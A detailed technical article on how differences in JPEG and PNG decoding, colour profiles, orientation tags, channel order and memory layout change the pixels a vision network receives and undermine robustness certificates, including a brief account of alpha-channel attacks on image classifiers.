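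The decoder is harder to identify on phones. libjpeg-turbo's developers say that most operating systems now use their library, but they don't list versions or settings. An app that uses the system's image loader gets the decoder that the phone supplies, and a system update can replace that decoder without any change to the app.

### TensorFlow's fast default

TensorFlow's documentation doesn't specify which inverse DCT method runs by default. The option `dct_method` is empty by default, which selects a "system-specific" method. A user can request the fast or the accurate integer version, but TensorFlow treats the request as a hint and may ignore it. In an older copy of the source code, TensorFlow's developers explain in a comment that they chose *ifast* as the default, "sacrificing image quality for speed".

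A Japanese programmer ran into this default when a research project's preprocessing gave different results after being moved from OpenCV to TensorFlow. For the blog post *TensorFlowからjpeg画像を読み込むとほかのモジュールと品質が変わるお話* (2021), the programmer loaded one JPEG with TensorFlow 2.6, OpenCV, Pillow and two other Python packages. The other four returned identical pixels, and TensorFlow's values differed from theirs by −5 to +3 levels. According to the post, requesting the accurate inverse DCT removes the difference.

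That remedy works for `decode_jpeg`, but the more general `decode_image` had no such option at the time and always used *ifast* for JPEGs. The current documentation for `decode_jpeg` recommends `decode_image` as the cleaner choice for code that also handles PNG and GIF files. A developer following this advice may lose control over the inverse DCT without realising it. The test covered one image and a TensorFlow release from 2021, so a team using a newer release should repeat it rather than rely on the exact range.

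### Several decoders in one NVIDIA pipeline

Moving JPEG decoding from a CPU to a GPU can change the upsampling method. In DALI, the `jpeg_fancy_upsampling` option, which is off by default, makes the `mixed` backend upsample the same way as the `cpu` backend. NVIDIA's description of the option doesn't specify which filter the GPU uses when it is off. If the GPU copies colour samples, pixels next to the red edge described earlier would differ by 28 levels from the CPU's.

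The `mixed` backend can also use more than one decoder in a single run. On NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, which have a dedicated JPEG circuit, DALI by default sends 65% of the work to that circuit and the rest to other decoders. Files that the GPU software cannot handle go to the CPU. NVIDIA does not promise in this documentation that these decoders all return the same pixels, so a test on one file may not predict the result for another.

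A file's format limits which decoders can handle it. According to an older NVIDIA manual, nvJPEG's hardware decoder accepts only baseline JPEGs with a single scan and one or three channels, which excludes progressive files. It also rejects two uncommon chroma subsampling formats, 4:1:0 and 4:1:1. If a phone app starts uploading progressive JPEGs, the server may have to use another decoder for them, even though nobody has changed it.

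Some automatic choices should be harmless. For example, DALI uses a different Huffman decoding method for images with more than a million pixels, which should affect speed but not pixel values.

### A new decoder from a package update

In the OpenCV thread, the choice of package changed the decoder. The thread's author created two nearly identical Python environments, one with OpenCV installed with pip and the other with conda. In each, a script loaded the same JPEG with OpenCV and with rasterio, a package for geographic images, and compared the red channels. They matched with the conda build but not with the pip build. After someone suggested printing OpenCV's build information, the author traced the difference to the JPEG library, which was libjpeg-turbo in one package and libjpeg in the other.

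The environments used Python 3.7, so current packages may contain other libraries. But the model code could have been the same in both, and a dependency list with only "OpenCV" on it would not have distinguished them. Beneš and colleagues also found that Pillow and the plotting package matplotlib used whichever libjpeg version a system provided, and that JPEGs written by OpenCV matched none of their fourteen libraries.

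Pillow's prebuilt packages now make the libjpeg-turbo version more predictable, although it still changes over time. Pillow moved to libjpeg-turbo 3.0.4 in release 11.0.0, to 3.1.1 in 11.3.0 and to 3.1.3 in 12.1.0. These updates look low-risk because libjpeg-turbo's release notes for the versions in between list no change to how it decodes ordinary 8-bit photographs. A different library is a bigger concern. Someone can build Pillow with MozJPEG, a version of libjpeg-turbo that Mozilla adapted to produce smaller files. Pillow 11.2.1 added a function that reports whether a build uses MozJPEG.

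PyTorch users faced a larger change when *torchvision 0.16.0* replaced libjpeg with libjpeg-turbo, partly to avoid compatibility problems with Pillow. The announcement does not say whether those problems involved pixel values. But judging by Beneš and colleagues' results, if the earlier library was version 7 or later, the update would have changed the decoded pixels of nearly every ordinary colour photograph. The change applies only to torchvision's ready-made packages. PyTorch's *decode_jpeg.cpp* uses whichever JPEG library it was compiled with, so a Linux distribution that builds its own copy can end up with a different one.

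The next move is to TorchCodec. PyTorch's *TorchVision 0.26 Release* said the image decoders were "staying in TorchVision", but in 0.29 PyTorch deprecated them and announced that a future release would remove them. Teams that use these functions will have to change their code, and can compare the old and new pixels when they do.

A change of default gives no such warning. PyTorch's *TorchCodec 0.12* switched GPU video decoding to a faster backend and described the change as transparent and backward-compatible. The same line of code used a different decoder after the update. The change concerned video rather than still images, but a system that classifies video frames would have received its input from the new backend.

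Small devices can contain two decoders with almost the same name. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and cameras, has dedicated JPEG hardware. In the forum thread *NVJPEG Decode acceleration, libnvjpeg, and NVJPEG_BACKEND_HARDWARE*, a developer got an error when trying to use it, then discovered that the device had two libraries called libnvjpeg. Only the device-specific library used the hardware; the other came with NVIDIA's general GPU software. On such a device, which decoder runs can depend on which folder the program searches for its libraries.

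### Speed as a reason to switch

Teams also change decoders on purpose, usually for speed. Iglovikov (2025) called image loading a critical bottleneck in machine learning and compared nine Python decoders in *Need for Speed*. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026) extended the comparison to twelve decoders in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*. They ran each decoder with eight parallel workers on four types of Google Cloud machine, three x86 and one Arm, and repeated every measurement five times. The files were already in memory, so disk speed did not affect the results.

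The benefit depended on the images. For 324 camera originals, typically 12 megapixels, the fastest decoder averaged only 1.09 times Pillow's speed. The second set had 1,668 files, including copies of the same photographs that had passed through Facebook, WhatsApp and other services. Its typical image was about a tenth as large. On these files, simplejpeg, imagecodecs and turbojpeg reached about 1.4 times Pillow's speed. On one AMD machine, imagecodecs loaded 110 images a second and Pillow loaded 79.

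A company that classifies millions of uploaded photographs has a good reason to replace Pillow if doing so gives it 40% more images per second. GPU decoding can be even more attractive, since PyTorch's *Torchvision 0.20 release* advertised speed-ups of up to ten times over a CPU. Neither figure measures the speed of a whole system, and faster decoding may gain nothing if the network is the slowest part.

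The fastest decoder also varied with the processor. On the mixed images, turbojpeg was fastest on Intel and imagecodecs on the other three machines. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky sensibly advise users to test a shortlist of decoders on the machine where they will run them. If the training and serving teams follow this advice on different hardware, they may choose different decoders. The benchmark compares the decoders' speed, not their pixel values, so it does not show how much their outputs would differ.

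Iglovikov and Kosarevsky ran a small compatibility check on two kinds of unusual JPEG. The first was a group of 276 progressive files from WhatsApp with empty markers where tables for entropy decoding should be. Eleven of the twelve decoders read all of them, and ajpegli read none. The second was a single valid file with four colour components instead of three, which only OpenCV, Pillow and simplejpeg returned as RGB. Only those three passed both checks, but one four-component file is too little evidence for a general ranking.

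Four-component JPEGs usually store amounts of cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, but packages disagree on whether a high number means more ink or less. PyTorch's tests subtract Pillow's four-component values from 255 before comparing them with torchvision's. A decoder can therefore return an array of the right shape with the wrong colours. A serving program may also try a fast decoder first and fall back to Pillow when it fails, in which case unusual files go through a different decoder from the rest.

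## What do PNG features, colour profiles and other metadata change?

PNG compression is lossless, so a PNG decoder, unlike a JPEG decoder, has no inverse DCT to approximate and no missing colour samples to fill in. In Debian's copy of the torchvision tests, a JPEG passes if torchvision's pixels differ from Pillow's by less than two levels on average, but a PNG's pixels must match exactly, or within one level when Pillow also converts the colour mode.

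Programs can build very different tensors from the same PNG. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the standard, distinguishes the image stored in the file from the "delivered image" that the decoder returns to the program. A decoder can always recover the stored image exactly, but the standard sets no format for the delivered image. Much of the information needed to interpret the stored numbers, such as their colour space, is in optional blocks called ancillary chunks, which a decoder may ignore. JPEG files can carry similar metadata. The resulting differences come mostly from choices made by the software rather than from rounding, and many are larger than those between JPEG decoders.

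### Bit depth, greyscale and palettes

PNG samples can have 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits, while most pipelines expect 8. A program can reduce a 16-bit file, such as a medical scan, in two ways. The more accurate method divides each value v by 257 and rounds to the nearest integer:

output = ⌊v × 255/65535 + 0.5⌋.

The faster method drops the lower 8 bits, which is the same as dividing by 256 and rounding down. It converts a value of 1,000 to 3, while the slower method converts it to 4. The results differ for about a quarter of the 65,536 possible values, always by one level.

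A decoder can also keep all 16 bits of each value in a 16-bit PNG. Torchvision has done this since version 0.21, returning integers from 0 to 65,535, whereas Pillow converts the values to 8 bits, according to a comment in torchvision's tests. If the code then divides by 255, white becomes 257 instead of 1. Tests that use only 8-bit PNGs will never trigger this error.

Files with fewer than 8 bits per sample need scaling in the other direction. In a 1-bit image, white is stored as 1, and the decoder has to turn it into 255. Without that step, the whole picture is almost black.

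Greyscale files have one channel, which is usually repeated to make three. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019), a study of colour errors, excluded 899 greyscale images from the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

A program can misread a palette PNG as greyscale without raising an error. A palette PNG contains a list of up to 256 colours and stores each pixel as a position in that list. Pillow opens the file with these positions as the pixel values unless the program requests a conversion to RGB. If entry 7 is the red (212, 43, 100), a program that mistakes positions for grey levels reads a red pixel as 7, which is nearly black. The missing channels would normally cause an error, but code written to support greyscale files copies the 7 into all three channels and continues.

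### Transparency

Many PNGs have a fourth channel, alpha, which gives each pixel's opacity from 0 (invisible) to the maximum value (solid). A network with three input channels has no place for it. The program can drop alpha and keep the stored colours, or it can blend the picture over a background. For each colour channel, blending computes

output = α × foreground + (1 − α) × background,

with all values on a scale from 0 to 1. Consider a red pixel, (255, 0, 0), with an opacity of one half:

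| Treatment | Resulting pixel |
|---|---|
| Drop alpha | (255, 0, 0) |
| Blend over black, using stored values | (128, 0, 0) |
| Blend over black, in linear light | (188, 0, 0) |
| Blend over white, using stored values | (255, 128, 128) |
| Blend over white, in linear light | (255, 188, 188) |

Stored pixel values are not proportional to light. Half the light of a full red is stored as 188, not 128, so two programs that agree on the background can still differ by 60 levels if one blends in linear light and the other blends the stored values. Adler and colleagues recommend blending in linear light, but they consider the shortcut of blending stored values directly not too harmful to image quality.

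The file doesn't determine the background colour either. A chunk called bKGD can hold a suggested colour, but a viewer with its own background, such as a web browser, should ignore it. For viewers with neither a suggested colour nor a background of their own, Adler and colleagues propose a medium grey of 153.

Fully transparent pixels can cause the largest differences, because they still have stored colours that viewers normally don't show. For example, a black logo may have a transparent background whose hidden pixels are also black. A browser shows the logo correctly on a white page, but a program that drops the alpha channel produces a solid black rectangle.

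PNG also has a compact form of transparency, the tRNS chunk, which can mark a single colour as transparent. In a 16-bit file, the decoder has to check for that colour before it reduces the values to 8 bits. Both 1,000 and 1,001 become 4 after rounding, so a decoder that reduces first could make opaque pixels transparent. The chunk is ancillary, so a decoder may also ignore it.

### When a person and a model see different pictures

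Attackers can exploit the difference between dropping alpha and blending it. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) describes images whose stored colours show a different picture from the blended result. In one example, a person sees an airplane while the AI system reports a baby carriage.

Xia and Chen tested the idea on a larger scale in 2025 with an attack called AlphaDog. They reported a 100% success rate with 6,500 examples against 100 image-recognition systems. The attacker does not need to send the target any trial queries. An experiment with 20 college-age participants supported the claim that people don't notice the manipulation, though the group was small and narrow. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the approach from still images to object detection in video.

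These attacks exploit the preprocessing code rather than a weakness in the network, so a robustness certificate does not protect against them. If the reference and serving pipelines both drop alpha and produce identical tensors, the certificate still applies fully, but it covers the hidden picture, while a human moderator approves the visible one. The attack fails if the program blends the image over the same background as the moderator's viewer, because the moderator and the network then receive the same picture.

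Animated PNGs can cause a similar mismatch without any transparency. Such a file contains a static image as well as the animation, and the static image need not be one of the frames. A browser plays the animation, while a program without animation support loads the static image, which could show something unrelated.

### Gamma and colour chunks

Image files usually store brightness on a curve that reserves more of the available levels for dark tones, where people notice small steps. A PNG can specify the curve in its gAMA chunk as an exponent γ, from which a decoder computes the intended light output:

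light = sample^(1/γ).

The usual value is about 1/2.2. Some graphics software instead writes values proportional to light, with γ = 1. A medium grey is then stored as 55. A decoder that applies the chunk converts this to the usual curve and returns

255 × (55/255)^(1/2.2) ≈ 127.

A decoder that ignores the chunk returns 55, which is 72 levels too low, so the picture looks far too dark. The error affects grey areas as much as coloured ones.

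PNG has several other ways to describe colour, and a file may use more than one. The standard ranks them:

| Chunk | Content | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| cICP | Codes from a video standard for the colour space, brightness curve and value range | 1 |
| iCCP | A complete colour profile | 2 |
| sRGB | A declaration that the values follow sRGB, the usual colour space of the web | 3 |
| cHRM and gAMA | The exact primary colours and white point, and the exponent γ | 4 |

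A decoder should use the highest-ranked colour chunk that it understands. If a file has both a cICP and an iCCP chunk, a decoder written for the 2025 edition uses cICP and an older decoder uses iCCP. The results match only if the two chunks describe the same colours. The standard encourages encoders that write a profile to add gAMA and cHRM chunks as a fallback, but these only approximate the profile.

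The cICP chunk can also indicate that a still image uses a high-dynamic-range brightness curve, or a limited value range like that of the video buffers described earlier. A program can misread this limited range in the same way. According to Adler and colleagues, programs without colour support typically ignore all of these chunks.

### Colour profiles in JPEG and PNG

*Image Classification and Optimized Image Reproduction* (2012) defines an International Color Consortium (ICC) profile as a block of data that describes a device's colour characteristics. A photograph's profile determines which real colour a triple such as (255, 0, 0) stands for. JPEG and PNG files can both contain an ICC profile.

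Display P3 is a good example because recent iPhones use it for photographs. It has the same white and the same brightness curve as sRGB, but its red and green primaries are more saturated. The same real colour therefore has different numbers in the two spaces. To convert the P3 pixel (234, 51, 35) to sRGB, a program first scales each value to run from 0 to 1 and undoes the brightness curve. For all but the darkest values s, the formula is

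light = ((s + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4,

which gives (0.823, 0.033, 0.017). The program then multiplies by a matrix that expresses these amounts of P3 red, green and blue in terms of the sRGB primaries:

R = 1.225 r − 0.225 g

G = −0.042 r + 1.042 g

B = −0.020 r − 0.079 g + 1.098 b

The result is within a thousandth of (1, 0, 0). Encoding it with the sRGB curve and scaling to 8 bits gives (255, 0, 0), the purest red sRGB can represent.

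A program that ignores the profile passes (234, 51, 35) to the network. If the network was trained on sRGB pictures, these values represent a duller red, and they differ from the correct sRGB values by 21, 51 and 35 levels. Muted colours change less, but the change can still exceed a certificate's radius. For example, a light brown of (200, 150, 120) in P3 becomes (209, 147, 115) in sRGB, and the 9-level change in red is larger than a radius of 8/255. Neutral greys have the same values in both spaces.

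Some P3 colours have no sRGB equivalent. For the P3 colour (255, 0, 0), the matrix gives a red value of 1.225, above the maximum of 1, and slightly negative green and blue values. If the program clips these to the permitted range, it returns (255, 0, 0), as would a program that ignores the profile. Another program might instead compress the colours near the limit to preserve their differences. The PNG standard leaves this step, called gamut mapping, to the decoder.

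A related error affects the white balance, the camera's correction for the colour of the light. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* found that changing a scene's white balance considerably altered which parts of the image a network relied on. Changing the white balance also shifts greys, so the finding does not transfer directly to profiles, but it suggests that networks respond to colour changes across a whole image.

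### Which software applies a profile?

Common Python tools generally return the stored numbers. Pillow keeps colour conversion in a separate module, ImageCms, which the program has to call. The Pillow *12.0.0* release notes (2025) state that pixel values contain no information about palettes or colour spaces. Once a program converts a Pillow image to a plain array, later code cannot tell P3 from sRGB unless the program passes the profile along. OpenCV's ordinary image-reading function does not apply the profile either.

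PyTorch documents options for colour mode, device and orientation in torchvision's JPEG decoder, but none for colour profiles. In its notice about the move to TorchCodec, PyTorch calls the new decoders "more complete" but doesn't mention profiles. A developer can check any decoder by loading the same P3 image with and without its profile. If the two arrays are identical, the decoder ignores the profile.

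The same design exists outside Python. In Servo's *decoder.rs*, part of a Rust image library, a decoder returns the profile through a separate function, and the calling program controls whether and how the profile is used.

Apple's image frameworks normally attach a colour space to each image and convert the values when an app draws the image into a buffer with another colour space. An iPhone app that draws a P3 photograph into an sRGB buffer would give the network (255, 0, 0) for the red pixel above, while a Python program that loads the same file with Pillow would give it (234, 51, 35). If the app's developer chose a P3 buffer instead, the values would match, with no change to the model or the decoder.

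### Four-colour JPEGs

A program can convert a four-component (CMYK) JPEG to RGB with fixed arithmetic or with a colour profile. With ink amounts from 0 to 1, the arithmetic for red is

R = 255 × (1 − C) × (1 − K),

where C is cyan and K is black. Green and blue use magenta and yellow in place of cyan. PyTorch uses fixed arithmetic of this kind in torchvision. It turns pure cyan into (0, 255, 255), a much brighter colour than cyan ink on paper. A common American printing profile gives roughly (0, 174, 239), a difference of about 81 levels in green.

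The disagreement described earlier, over whether a high number means more ink or less, has a more drastic effect. White paper has no ink in any channel, so a program that reads the scale backwards interprets it as full ink in all four and returns black.

In its tests, torchvision leaves a CMYK file with four channels by default and converts it only when the caller asks for RGB. That may be why it failed Iglovikov and Kosarevsky's four-component check, which required a three-channel result. Torchvision's tests for GPU decoding skip CMYK files, so they don't cover what happens to these images after a switch to a GPU.

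### Sideways photographs

A phone usually stores a photograph in the orientation of its sensor, however the user holds it, and writes an orientation tag into the EXIF data, a block of camera metadata. The tag has eight possible values, one for each combination of quarter turns and mirroring. A value of 1 means the picture is already upright, and 6 means the viewing software should rotate it 90 degrees clockwise.

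Torchvision's *decode_image* does not apply an image's stored orientation unless the caller sets an option, while NVIDIA's DALI turns the image upright by default. A team that trains with DALI and serves with torchvision therefore feeds sideways photographs to its network unless someone changes a setting. Even that may not work on a GPU, because torchvision's JPEG decoder supports the option only on a CPU.

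Pillow has a separate function for applying the orientation tag, and torchvision's tests confirm that the two libraries agree once both apply it. It is less clear whether to apply the tag to PNGs. They can contain EXIF data, but Adler and colleagues recommend treating it as historical unless the decoder has other grounds to trust it. An editor may have turned the picture upright without updating the tag, and applying the tag would then turn it again.

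A rotation moves nearly every pixel and can change any value by up to 255 levels, so no small certified region covers the rotated image. Checking the array's shape often won't reveal the change, because the shape stays the same after a quarter turn of a square image, or after a half turn or mirroring of any image.

*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) retracts two experiments because its loading code opened files with Pillow and converted them to RGB without applying the orientation tag. The study sent slightly altered photographs to commercial image generators and compared the outputs with the originals. In four of 15 runs on one sideways photograph, Google's Gemini appeared to invert the brightness because it had turned the picture upright and the code compared the result with the sideways original.

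The author discovered the error only by looking at the images while preparing a figure. The numerical results had given little indication of it. In another experiment, 28 of 100 photographs had the wrong orientation, but correcting them raised the detection rate for altered images only from 99% to 100%, with no false alarms before or after.

In an audit of the study's wider pool, 121 of 726 files (17%) had a tag that called for a rotation or reflection. The breakdown by tag adds up to only 626 files, so the share may be closer to 19%. The files were one researcher's collection, not a sample of public uploads, but they suggest that such photographs are common enough to matter.

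*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that most image datasets do not include EXIF tags, so studying cameras and their settings required downloading photographs with their metadata from Flickr. A pipeline can therefore score well on a benchmark and still mishandle the tags in many photographs straight from a phone. Counts of images with transparency, wide-gamut profiles or CMYK colour are harder to find, so a team that accepts uploads has to measure how often these occur in its own traffic.

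## What happens when red and blue are swapped?

A swap of red and blue comes from the program, so it affects every colour image the program loads, whereas metadata errors affect only the files that carry the metadata. An ordinary image array stores each pixel as three numbers in a row, with no label for which one is red. If one function writes red, green, blue (RGB) and the next reads blue, green, red (BGR), a blue sky turns orange.

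### Where the two orders come from

Most BGR images come from OpenCV. Its first developers chose that order because it was popular among camera makers and software companies at the time, according to *bgr order in opencv*, from a Packt programming book. Windows, for instance, puts blue first, then green and red, when a programmer writes a colour as a hexadecimal number. Caffe, an influential early neural network framework, and its successor Caffe2 adopted BGR from OpenCV, as Li, Dakkak and colleagues explain in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019). The frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet use RGB. Few people train networks in Caffe today, but other libraries still distribute networks that follow its convention.

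OpenCV kept BGR as its default channel order in version 5.0. According to OpenCV's *Image file reading and writing*, the functions that load a colour image from a file or from memory return BGR, and the function that saves an image expects BGR. A caller can request RGB with the option `IMREAD_COLOR_RGB`. OpenCV's *Flags used for image file reading and writing* defines the older option `IMREAD_COLOR` as BGR, although its name doesn't include the order.

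In a forum thread, *How imshow recognize the color space in Mat*, a user asked which variable in OpenCV's image type records the colour format. The answer was that none does, and the programmer has to keep track. Pisarevsky proposed adding a colour-format label in *OE 5. OpenCV 5*, a draft plan for the new version. The loading function would set the label, operations such as resizing and blurring would pass it on, and OpenCV's own neural-network module would take it into account. The plan describes the loss of accuracy from the wrong channel order as "annoying and hard-to-catch". But the 5.0 documentation for loading images doesn't mention such a label, and it would not help once a program copied the pixels from OpenCV into another framework's tensor.

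### The right order depends on the weights

Keras, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, supplies a preprocessing function with three modes, which Keras describes in its source code. All three start from an RGB image:

| Mode | Order the network receives | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| `caffe` (the default) | BGR | Subtract each channel's ImageNet mean; stay on the 0-to-255 scale |
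| `tf` | RGB | Rescale to run from −1 to 1 |
| `torch` | RGB | Rescale to run from 0 to 1, then normalise each channel |

The VGG networks take BGR input, according to Keras' *VGG preprocessing utilities*. TensorFlow's *preprocess input* converts images to BGR for ResNet as well, but PyTorch's versions of ResNet take RGB. A team that replaces one ResNet-50 with another may therefore need to reverse the channel order.

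The `caffe` mode is easy to get wrong because the function itself reverses the channels. A developer who reads that VGG needs BGR might load the picture with OpenCV, which returns BGR, and then call the Keras function. The function then reverses the channels, so the network receives RGB.

Research papers also disagree on this point. Qiu and colleagues use Inception as an example of a network that takes BGR. But in the question *preprocessing function of inception v3 in keras*, a programmer quotes the Keras code for Inception-v3 and asks why it has no reversal. The settings from Dakkak and colleagues quoted earlier also specify RGB for Inception-v3. Both orders could be right for different sets of weights.

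### How far a swap moves the input

Let S be the operation that exchanges the first and third channels of a tensor x, and let R and B be the red and blue channels of x. Green stays where it is. In the other two channels, every value changes by the difference between red and blue at that pixel, so

largest-change distance: ‖Sx − x‖ = max |R − B|

Euclidean distance: ‖Sx − x‖ = √2 · ‖R − B‖.

The factor √2 appears because each difference occurs twice, once in each channel.

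Swapping red and blue turns a brick-red pixel of (200, 50, 40) into (40, 50, 200). The largest-change distance is 160 levels, or 0.63 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is twenty times a radius of 8/255. The Euclidean distance is 0.89, so changing this pixel alone puts the image outside a Euclidean radius of 0.5. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image has a fairly mild colour, with red and blue differing by 20 levels, the Euclidean distance is about 25.

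Swapping red and blue doesn't change pixels where the two values are equal, such as grey, pure green or pure magenta. A chest X-ray stored as an RGB file is therefore unaffected. A colour photograph stays within a largest-change radius of 8/255 only if red and blue differ by at most 8 levels at every pixel. For a 224 by 224 image to stay within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the root-mean-square difference between red and blue can be at most 0.4 levels, which in practice means a grey picture.

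### A region of the same size in another place

Swapping channels changes the position of values in a tensor, but not the values themselves. Both distances depend only on the set of differences between two tensors, so for any tensors z and x,

‖Sz − Sx‖ = ‖z − x‖.

S therefore maps the region of radius r around x onto the region of the same shape and radius around Sx. A swapped image also stays within the limits on pixel values, since its values still run from 0 to 1.

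Suppose a verifier examines f∘S, the network with a swap in front of it, at the input x. It has to show that f(Sz) is the same class for every z within r of x. The tensors Sz are exactly the tensors within r of Sx, so the verifier is proving the same statement as if it had examined f at Sx. The same equivalence holds for randomized smoothing, because the Gaussian noise has the same spread in every channel and a swap doesn't change its distribution.

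If a team swaps the channels by mistake during verification, the verifier still works normally and returns valid certificates with ordinary radii, but they apply to the network's behaviour around images with the wrong colours. If the serving pipeline has the right order, those certificates don't cover its inputs unless the images are almost grey. With a largest-change radius of 8/255, the regions around x and Sx don't overlap if red and blue differ by more than 16 levels at any pixel.

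### Moving the swap into the network

A developer can correct for swapped channels without changing the image. The first layer of most image classifiers is a convolution, which slides small filters over the image. Each filter has a separate grid of weights, or slice, for each of the three channels. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds the products from all three channels, and adds a constant.

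Because the layer simply adds the three channels' contributions, exchanging two channels has the same effect as exchanging their weights. Write W₁, W₂ and W₃ for a filter's slices and ∗ for the multiply-and-add operation. On the swapped image, the filter computes

W₁ ∗ B + W₂ ∗ G + W₃ ∗ R,

and a filter with its first and third slices exchanged computes on the original image

W₃ ∗ R + W₂ ∗ G + W₁ ∗ B.

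If a filter's red and blue weights are swapped along with the pixel's red and blue values, its output stays the same because the sum contains the same products. For example, a filter that covers a single pixel, with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, gives 100 + 5 − 16 = 89 on the brick-red pixel (200, 50, 40). If the pixel arrives as (40, 50, 200), the result is 20 + 5 − 80 = −55. With the weights reordered to −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the swapped pixel gives 89 again.

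The exchange is mathematically exact, although adding the products in a different order can cause tiny floating-point differences. It adds no computation when the network runs. If the network normalises its input before the convolution, the developer must also exchange the red and blue normalisation constants.

Let S swap the red and blue channels, and let f′ be the network with the corresponding weights exchanged, so that f′(Sx) = f(x). A certificate for f at x then gives a certificate for f′ at Sx with the same radius. But f and f′ have identical layers and accept tensors of the same shape, so the input check will pass even if someone loads the wrong file.

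### Two corrections cancel out

Applying the swap S twice restores the original order, so a correction works if exactly one part of the system makes it, but the error comes back if two parts do.

Deployment tools make it easy to add a second correction by accident. OpenVINO, Intel's software for converting networks and running them on its hardware, has long had an option called `reverse_input_channels`. Its documentation warns that results may be incorrect if the input order differs from the order used in training. On a support page, Intel describes a typical case in which a Keras model gave correct results before conversion and wrong ones afterwards, because most TensorFlow models use RGB while OpenVINO's example programs expected BGR. Intel suggests either converting the model with the reversal option or changing the order in the image-loading code.

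The sample code for the second method loads an image in BGR order with OpenCV, then applies a conversion named "RGB to BGR". The result is still RGB, because converting in either direction swaps red and blue. A reader who trusts the name would conclude that the result is BGR and might add another swap.

Luxonis, which makes cameras that can run neural networks, describes the same choice in *Manual Conversion with OpenVino (RVC2 & RVC3)*. Its camera software delivers BGR by default, so a developer can either use the reversal option when converting the model or switch the camera to RGB. If one engineer does the first and another does the second, the two changes cancel out and the network receives the wrong order again.

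OpenVINO's *[LEGACY] Embedding Preprocessing Computation* describes how the converter can also add operations to the model to subtract means, divide by scales, reverse the channels or change the axis order. The application then has fewer steps to get wrong, but it must stop doing any that the model now performs. In a newer interface, the developer lists the steps explicitly. According to OpenVINO C# API's *PreProcessSteps.reverse_channels Method*, the reversal requires a declared channel axis, and a related colour-conversion step reverses channels only in NHWC tensors, so a correct swap depends on correct information about the axes.

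### Normalisation constants in the wrong order

Channel order also matters when a program normalises the pixels, because red and blue have different constants. With the ImageNet values given earlier, the program subtracts 0.485 from red and 0.406 from blue, then divides by 0.229 and 0.225. The pixels and the constants can each be in the wrong order, which gives four possible results for the brick-red pixel (200, 50, 40) in a network that expects RGB:

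| Pixel order | Constant order | First channel | Second channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.31 | −1.16 | −1.11 |
| Swapped | Right | −1.43 | −1.16 | 1.68 |
| Right | Swapped | 1.68 | −1.16 | −1.43 |
| Swapped | Swapped | −1.11 | −1.16 | 1.31 |

The mismatch in the third row is the hardest to notice because the colours are in their proper places. Exchanging the constants gives the image a reddish tint, equivalent to raising red by 18 to 23 levels and lowering blue by about the same amount in the original pixels. Unlike a plain swap, this also affects grey pixels, so the chest X-ray that was safe before now falls well outside a largest-change radius of 8/255. The means given for `caffe` mode in the programmer's question are 103.939 for blue and 123.68 for red, so exchanging them shifts both channels by 19.7 levels, in opposite directions.

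The deviations also set the size of the certified region. A radius of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes

(8/255) / 0.229 = 0.137 for red and (8/255) / 0.225 = 0.139 for blue.

If a specification for the verifier swaps the red and blue values, the region covers 8.14 levels of red but only 7.86 levels of blue. This discrepancy is small next to the 20-level shift of the centre, but it still makes the claim of 8 levels false, because a change of exactly 8 levels in blue falls outside the region the verifier checked.

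### Why the program still seems to work

A swapped photograph keeps its outlines and textures. Edges in the red channel move to the blue channel, and vice versa, but stay in the same place in the image. Green, which contributes most to brightness, doesn't change. With the JPEG weights for brightness, a swap changes each pixel's brightness by 0.185 × (B − R). The brick-red pixel therefore drops from about 94 to 64, although its red and blue values each change by 160.

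The filters in the first layer show the same thing more precisely. Subtracting a filter's output on the original image from its output on the swapped one gives

(W₁ − W₃) ∗ (B − R).

Swapping red and blue does not change the output of a filter that weights them equally, such as one that detects edges between light and dark regardless of colour. The output changes most for filters that contrast red with blue, and only where the picture is colourful. This is consistent with how Qiu and colleagues explain the accuracy losses of 7 to 19 percentage points that they measured. They suggest that the loss depends on how much a network relies on structure versus exact pixel values.

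Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model*, expect a swap to cause errors on objects that people recognise by colour, such as lemons. In their later paper, they also suggest that images not defined by their colours would still get the right label. They present this as intuition, and it is probably too optimistic. A swap changes the output of every colour-sensitive filter, so an image that the network only just classified correctly could get the wrong label even if its colours seem irrelevant to a person.

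Looking at the image may not reveal the swap. OpenCV's display function treats every three-channel image as BGR, so a BGR array looks normal on screen even if the network needs RGB. If the developer correctly converts the array to RGB, the same function shows faces as blue, and the developer may remove the conversion the network needs in order to fix the picture.

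## What happens when image axes are read in the wrong order?

An axis error moves values to other pixels, and usually to other channels as well, whereas swapping red and blue leaves every value at its own pixel. Memory is a single line of numbered cells, so a program has to store an image's values in some order. If a second program assumes a different order, it builds a different picture from the same numbers.

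Two orders are common, NCHW and NHWC. NCHW stores all the red values of an image, then all the green, then all the blue. PyTorch uses it by default, and so does the convolution operation in ONNX. NHWC stores the three colours of the first pixel, then the three colours of the second, and so on. TensorFlow uses it by default, and Pillow and OpenCV images become arrays in the same height, width, channel order. A PyTorch pipeline therefore has to rearrange nearly every colour image it loads.

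### Where each value sits

Let C, H and W be the number of channels, rows and columns, and let n, c, h and w be the image, channel, row and column of one value, all counted from zero. Its position in memory is

NCHW: ((n·C + c)·H + h)·W + w

NHWC: ((n·H + h)·W + w)·C + c.

Take a 2 by 2 colour image with pixels 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The twelve values are stored like this:

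| Layout | Order in memory |
|---|---|
| NCHW | R1 R2 R3 R4 G1 G2 G3 G4 B1 B2 B3 B4 |
| NHWC | R1 G1 B1 R2 G2 B2 R3 G3 B3 R4 G4 B4 |

The green value of pixel 3 has c = 1, h = 1 and w = 0, so the formulas give position 6 under NCHW and 7 under NHWC.

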